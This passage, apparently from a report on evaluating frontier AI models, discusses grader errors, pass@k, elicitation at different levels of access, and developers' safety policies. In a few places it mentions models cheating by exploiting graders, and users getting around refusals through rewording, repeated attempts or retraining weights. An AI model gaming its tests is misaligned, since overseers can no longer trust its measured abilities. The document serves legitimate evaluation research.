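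Reviews can also be one-sided in a way that lowers scores. METR's maintainers spent most of their time on patches that had passed, and METR assumed in its main analysis that every failed patch deserved to fail. A review that looks only for cheating can only lower a score, so if evaluators also ignore refusals and crashed runs, their final figure will tend to be too low.

Reviewers can avoid this bias without reading every run. In the example with 100 tasks, they could check 30 of the 60 passes and 20 of the 40 failures, chosen at random. If they found five wrong verdicts in each group, they would estimate 10 false positives and 10 false negatives overall, and leave the score at 60. The estimate would be rough, but not biased in either direction.

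### The balance for different kinds of evaluation

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what the grader checks and who built it. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while tests of code more often err by accepting wrong programs. Language models used as judges also tend to err by accepting. The table combines these tendencies with the other errors. Its entries are judgements, because almost no study has measured every error on the same benchmark.

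| Kind of evaluation | Probable net error | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions with exact answers | Downward | Wrong reference answers and strict checkers; few lucky guesses |
| Multiple-choice questions | Upward for weak models, unmeasured for strong ones | Guessing and contamination against faulty questions |
| Short programming exercises | Upward | Too few tests; public solutions |
| SWE-bench Verified, as a test of fixing bugs | Unclear | Strict tests against weak tests and contamination |
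| SWE-bench Verified, as a measure of usable code | Upward | Tests ignore much of what maintainers require |
| Cybersecurity and biology tests with a check for cheating | Downward | Refusals, small token budgets and simple scaffolds |
| Time horizons above 16 hours | Unmeasured | Too few long tasks; cheating |
| Open-ended research and judgement | Unmeasured | Few tests and no agreed way to grade them |

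A rough calculation for SWE-bench Verified shows why it is unclear whether errors raise or lower scores overall. The 30 leading submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's study passed an average of about 373 of the 500 problems. If 7.8% of those passes were wrong, as in the study of three earlier systems, each submission received undeserved credit for about 29 problems. The typical submission lost at most 45 problems to strict tests. If it lost all 45, the net loss of 16 would make its score about 3 points too low, but some passes came from memory, and nobody has measured how many. Strict tests matter more on difficult tasks. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 13% of the tasks that would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and 58% of those that would take more than an hour.

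The balance also changes as models improve. In the formula from the first section, the reported score equals the true success rate p when

p = (1 − b)f / [1 − (1 − b)(r − f)]

If 10% of items are impossible to pass (b = 0.10) and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (r = 0.90) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10), the errors that raise scores and those that lower them cancel at a true success rate of p = 32%. Scores are too high for models below this point and too low for models above it, as with the language model judge on MATH-500. A benchmark that overestimates models in its first year can therefore underestimate their stronger successors, even if its faults stay the same.

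Cheating can reverse this trend, because a model that exploits the grader gets credit for more of the tasks it can't do. If f rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the errors cancel at about 65% instead of 32%. An evaluator therefore has to estimate f for each model from a sample of that model's passes.

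## How test conditions compare with those of a skilled user

Even a score that records every pass and failure correctly describes a model's performance under only one set of conditions, and people use the model under others. For example, a programmer trying to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice can explain the problem again if the model misunderstands it, and give it access to the payment records if it can't see them. She can tell it to continue if it stops early, or start a new conversation if one goes badly. But the records may be incomplete, the payment system may be undocumented, and a safety filter may block a question about card numbers.

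### Which false failures a user would meet

The table covers each cause of false failure. A skilled user here means someone who has some time and money and reaches the model through its programming interface, which lets the user's own software send requests. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Cause of false failure | Would the user meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or incomplete question | Sometimes | Real requests can be vague too, but the user can supply the missing fact |
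| Wrong reference answer | No | Real work has no answer key |
| Checker that rejects a right answer | No | The user reads the answer or tries it out |
| Hidden tests with unstated requirements | Sometimes | Real projects have unwritten conventions, but the user can explain them or ask for a change |
| Required answer format | Rarely | People can read free text, and a second step can convert it for software |
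| Wrong chat template or faulty host | Sometimes | This mostly affects open models, and the user can change hosts |
| Missing tool or weak scaffold | Briefly | The user can add the tool or switch to another agent |
| Token or time limit | As a cost | The user can pay for more if the result is worth it |
| Crash or rejected request | Yes, with little effect | The user tries again |
| Refusal or safety filter | Often, in sensitive fields | Rewording may help, but the provider may close the account |
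| Waiting for approval | Briefly | The user replies |
| Stopping early | Briefly | The user asks for more, if they notice that something is missing |

The model in the first section's example solved 80% of the valid items, but broken items and a strict grader lowered its score to 64.8%. A user with similar tasks would get a correct answer on the first attempt about 80% of the time, before adding any tools.

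Some failures that evaluators would call spurious also happen in ordinary use. Under METR's guidelines on the ARC Evals website, a task has a bug if a website blocks the agent for looking like a bot, but the same website would also block a user's agent. An evaluator who corrects this failure learns more about the model's ability but less about how useful it will be.

Users face problems that most tests leave out. A test environment starts in a known state, and the evaluator can reset it after a mistake. If a programmer's agent deletes real payment records, she may not be able to recover them. Other people may also change the system while the agent is working, and her problem may have no solution.

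### Repeated attempts

Many evaluations give a model one attempt at each task, while a user can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts. Evaluators call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

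The calculation assumes the attempts are close to independent. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 20% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 89 of them. If it always solves the same 20 and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 20. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten attempts will solve about 50. The first score is about the same in all three cases, so it can't show how much repetition would help. A user can make the attempts less alike by changing the prompt, the scaffold or the model.

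The user must also be able to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, a user who picks at random from ten answers will still be right only 20% of the time. Suppose instead that the user checks each answer, accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and stops at the first one accepted. Within ten attempts, this user will end up with a right answer about 66% of the time and a wrong one about 29% of the time.

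Some successes are easy to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof, and an attacker knows when a break-in has worked. It's much harder to tell whether a research plan is good or a laboratory procedure will work, and a practical test may take months. In the AutoLab calculation described earlier, new attempts raised the average score if the scaffold kept the best result but lowered it if the scaffold kept the last one.

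Failures can also limit how many attempts a user gets. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden task has a 20% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 20% chance that the provider closes the account. The risk of closure lowers the chance of success within ten attempts from 89% to about 55%, unless the user can open another account. A break-in attempt that alerts the victim has a similar effect.

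METR imagined an agent that performed as well on each task as the best real agent for that task. It doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly that good if each task allowed only one attempt. A user who can make many attempts and recognise the best one may get closer to that performance.

### Gains from better prompts, tools and light training

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that people can improve a model's performance after training in many ways, from careful prompts to external tools, and sets out how to measure the gains. The size of the gain depends heavily on how poor the original conditions were.

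Some of the largest gains, including those from Naptime, date from 2024 and no longer reflect current testing. The original tests gave the models almost no help, but evaluators have since made tools and step-by-step reasoning standard.

In 2026, AISI found that a larger token budget greatly lengthened models' time horizons in cybersecurity, while METR found no measurable gain from replacing a simple scaffold with Claude Code. A user who already has a good agent may therefore gain more from a larger budget than from switching scaffolds, at least on long tasks.

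There is less evidence on light training, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular kind of work. In its 2024 guidelines, METR expected light training to remove refusals and careless habits, but had not tested whether it did.

Anthropic's 2023 policy for managing catastrophic risks called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold safety buffer in training scale between the tested models and a dangerous level of capability. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced both figures with more general requirements in October 2024. It had found that specific methods can quickly go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

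Even a leading developer can leave basic techniques out of its evaluations. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked step-by-step reasoning prompts or best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. It believed the risk of substantially underestimating its models' abilities was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

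### Four levels of access

How much people can get out of a model depends on their access to it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that a developer have a red team of testers stand in for the people it is worried about. If the red team has more skill and labour than those people, its best result is an upper bound on what they could achieve. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists put together.

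People who use only the public interface, such as a chat website, get the tools, usage limits and safeguards that the developer has chosen. An evaluator can predict what they will usually achieve by testing the product as it is. Estimating an upper bound on misuse requires testing with the product's best settings, a helpful-only model and many attempts, because some users will get around the refusals.

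Users of the programming interface can build their own scaffold, connect their own tools and run thousands of attempts automatically, although the provider can still block requests and close accounts. To find the upper limit of what these users can do, an evaluator should try several strong scaffolds with a large token budget and the tools a well-prepared attacker could obtain. If the provider also lets customers train the model through the interface, the evaluator has to include that training.

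People who download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can train it further and remove its refusals, and the provider can't cut off their access. The evaluator should therefore train the model on the dangerous task before testing it, and allow for methods that don't exist yet. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can build a red team that represents "the entirety of the ML research community".

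If a developer keeps the weights secure on its own servers, Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as prompting and training methods improve, so that the developer can respond if the model becomes dangerous. A developer that has released the weights can still repeat the tests, but it can't withdraw the model. In its guidelines, METR treats stolen weights as a similar reason to put more effort into elicitation.

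Staff inside a laboratory may be able to use unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards and internal tools. A test of the public product is weak evidence of what they can do. To measure that, an evaluator needs the strongest internal model and the same tools, but an outside evaluator may not know what exists. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not independently verify, that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

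Anthropic also addresses insiders in its current policy. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, every leading developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use AI to do catastrophic harm. The argument should account for less restricted internal tools and unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

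### What official rules ask for

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to match the abilities of likely misusers when they test a model. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the tests must also match the model's expected use, for example by including equivalent scaffolds and tools. So a developer that plans to sell its model inside a coding agent can't rely only on tests of the bare model.

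The code also requires evaluation teams to have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". Teams should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks.

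These requirements apply to the full assessment before release. Developers can use lighter tests during development. They also need independent outside evaluators for the full assessment, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

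OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most specific standard published by any of the three leading American developers. It says that evaluations should approximate everything the expected attacker could get from the model. The evaluators use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses the test questions for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the evaluators should also train the model further. A significant change in access, such as letting customers train a model, can require a new assessment.

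OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's "critical" level in cybersecurity. Under this approach, OpenAI doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous before responding.

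Anthropic's policy has become less specific about elicitation. The October 2024 version required evaluators to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. In November 2025 the company's assessments still included elicitation under attacker scenarios, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, sets no standard for elicitation. It commits the company to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

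Anthropic (2026) says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, describes how it evaluates capabilities and is the document it uses to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other regulations. Anthropic may therefore have elicitation requirements even though its voluntary policy sets no standard for elicitation.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a cybersecurity threshold, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A benchmark score isn't enough to determine this, because the evaluator also has to estimate what a person could do with the model's help. In a separate document on technical safety, Google DeepMind aims to match the effort of a motivated bad actor.

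Companies vary widely in what they report about their tests. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute covers eight developers. Anthropic reported results for five attempts per question on a virology test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts on hacking challenges for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind used 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though they may have used some without reporting them.

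The number of attempts a model gets can greatly affect its measured ability. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50. An evaluator who reports only "solved" or "not solved" could make the same model look weak or strong, depending on how many attempts they allow.

### Benchmark scores as lower or upper bounds

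OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. In its late 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the real world.

One reason to treat an evaluation result as a lower bound on a model's ability is that users collectively make far more attempts than evaluators. An evaluation team may have 20 business days, while a popular model has millions of users for many months. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task on 0.1% of attempts. An evaluator who makes 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing a success. If 10,000 people each try once, about ten will succeed. Users can also share what works and use tools released after the evaluation ends.

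METR watched agents at work and found that they rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers found little or no gain in productivity from AI, even on short tasks, although the models of the time had time horizons of about an hour. That study is now old, and it measured how much AI helped skilled people on projects they knew, not what an agent can do alone.

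A benchmark score can underestimate what a model is able to do on the benchmark's tasks and still overestimate how often it succeeds at ordinary work. Suppose a model passes 50% of the tasks on one attempt with an ordinary scaffold. With a better scaffold and ten attempts, it might pass 80% of the same tasks. On messier jobs in a real company, it might finish only 30% on one attempt.

The choice of bound also depends on the risk. METR was studying whether AI could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive and spread without human help. Both would require an agent to work reliably through many messy steps. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of success and no retries, the agent finishes it only 13% of the time. By contrast, someone searching for a security flaw can fail hundreds of times and needs only one success. METR's report did not assess misuse by people, so its argument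 for an upper bound doesn't cover that risk.

Later evidence supports each view in a different area. In METR's 2026 review of programming patches, maintainers would have merged far fewer patches than had passed the tests, which fits the view that test scores are an upper bound on usable work. AISI's results with larger token budgets fit the view that scores are a lower bound in cybersecurity, where an agent can often tell whether an attack has worked. GPT-6 Astra's contributions to open mathematical problems show that models can also do well outside benchmarks when people can check the answer.

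METR's conclusion that the risk was low also depended on a forecast. An aggressive projection put the time horizon of OpenAI's models at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low to pose the risks it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol's results from June 2026 can't show whether the forecast held, because they depend heavily on how METR counts cheating and come from a revised set of tasks.

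METR's 2024 guidelines suggest that evaluators later compare their projections with what agents achieve. Researchers could also test how well a benchmark predicts real use by giving skilled users and the evaluators' agents the same messy tasks and recording the cost, the number of attempts and the quality of the finished work.
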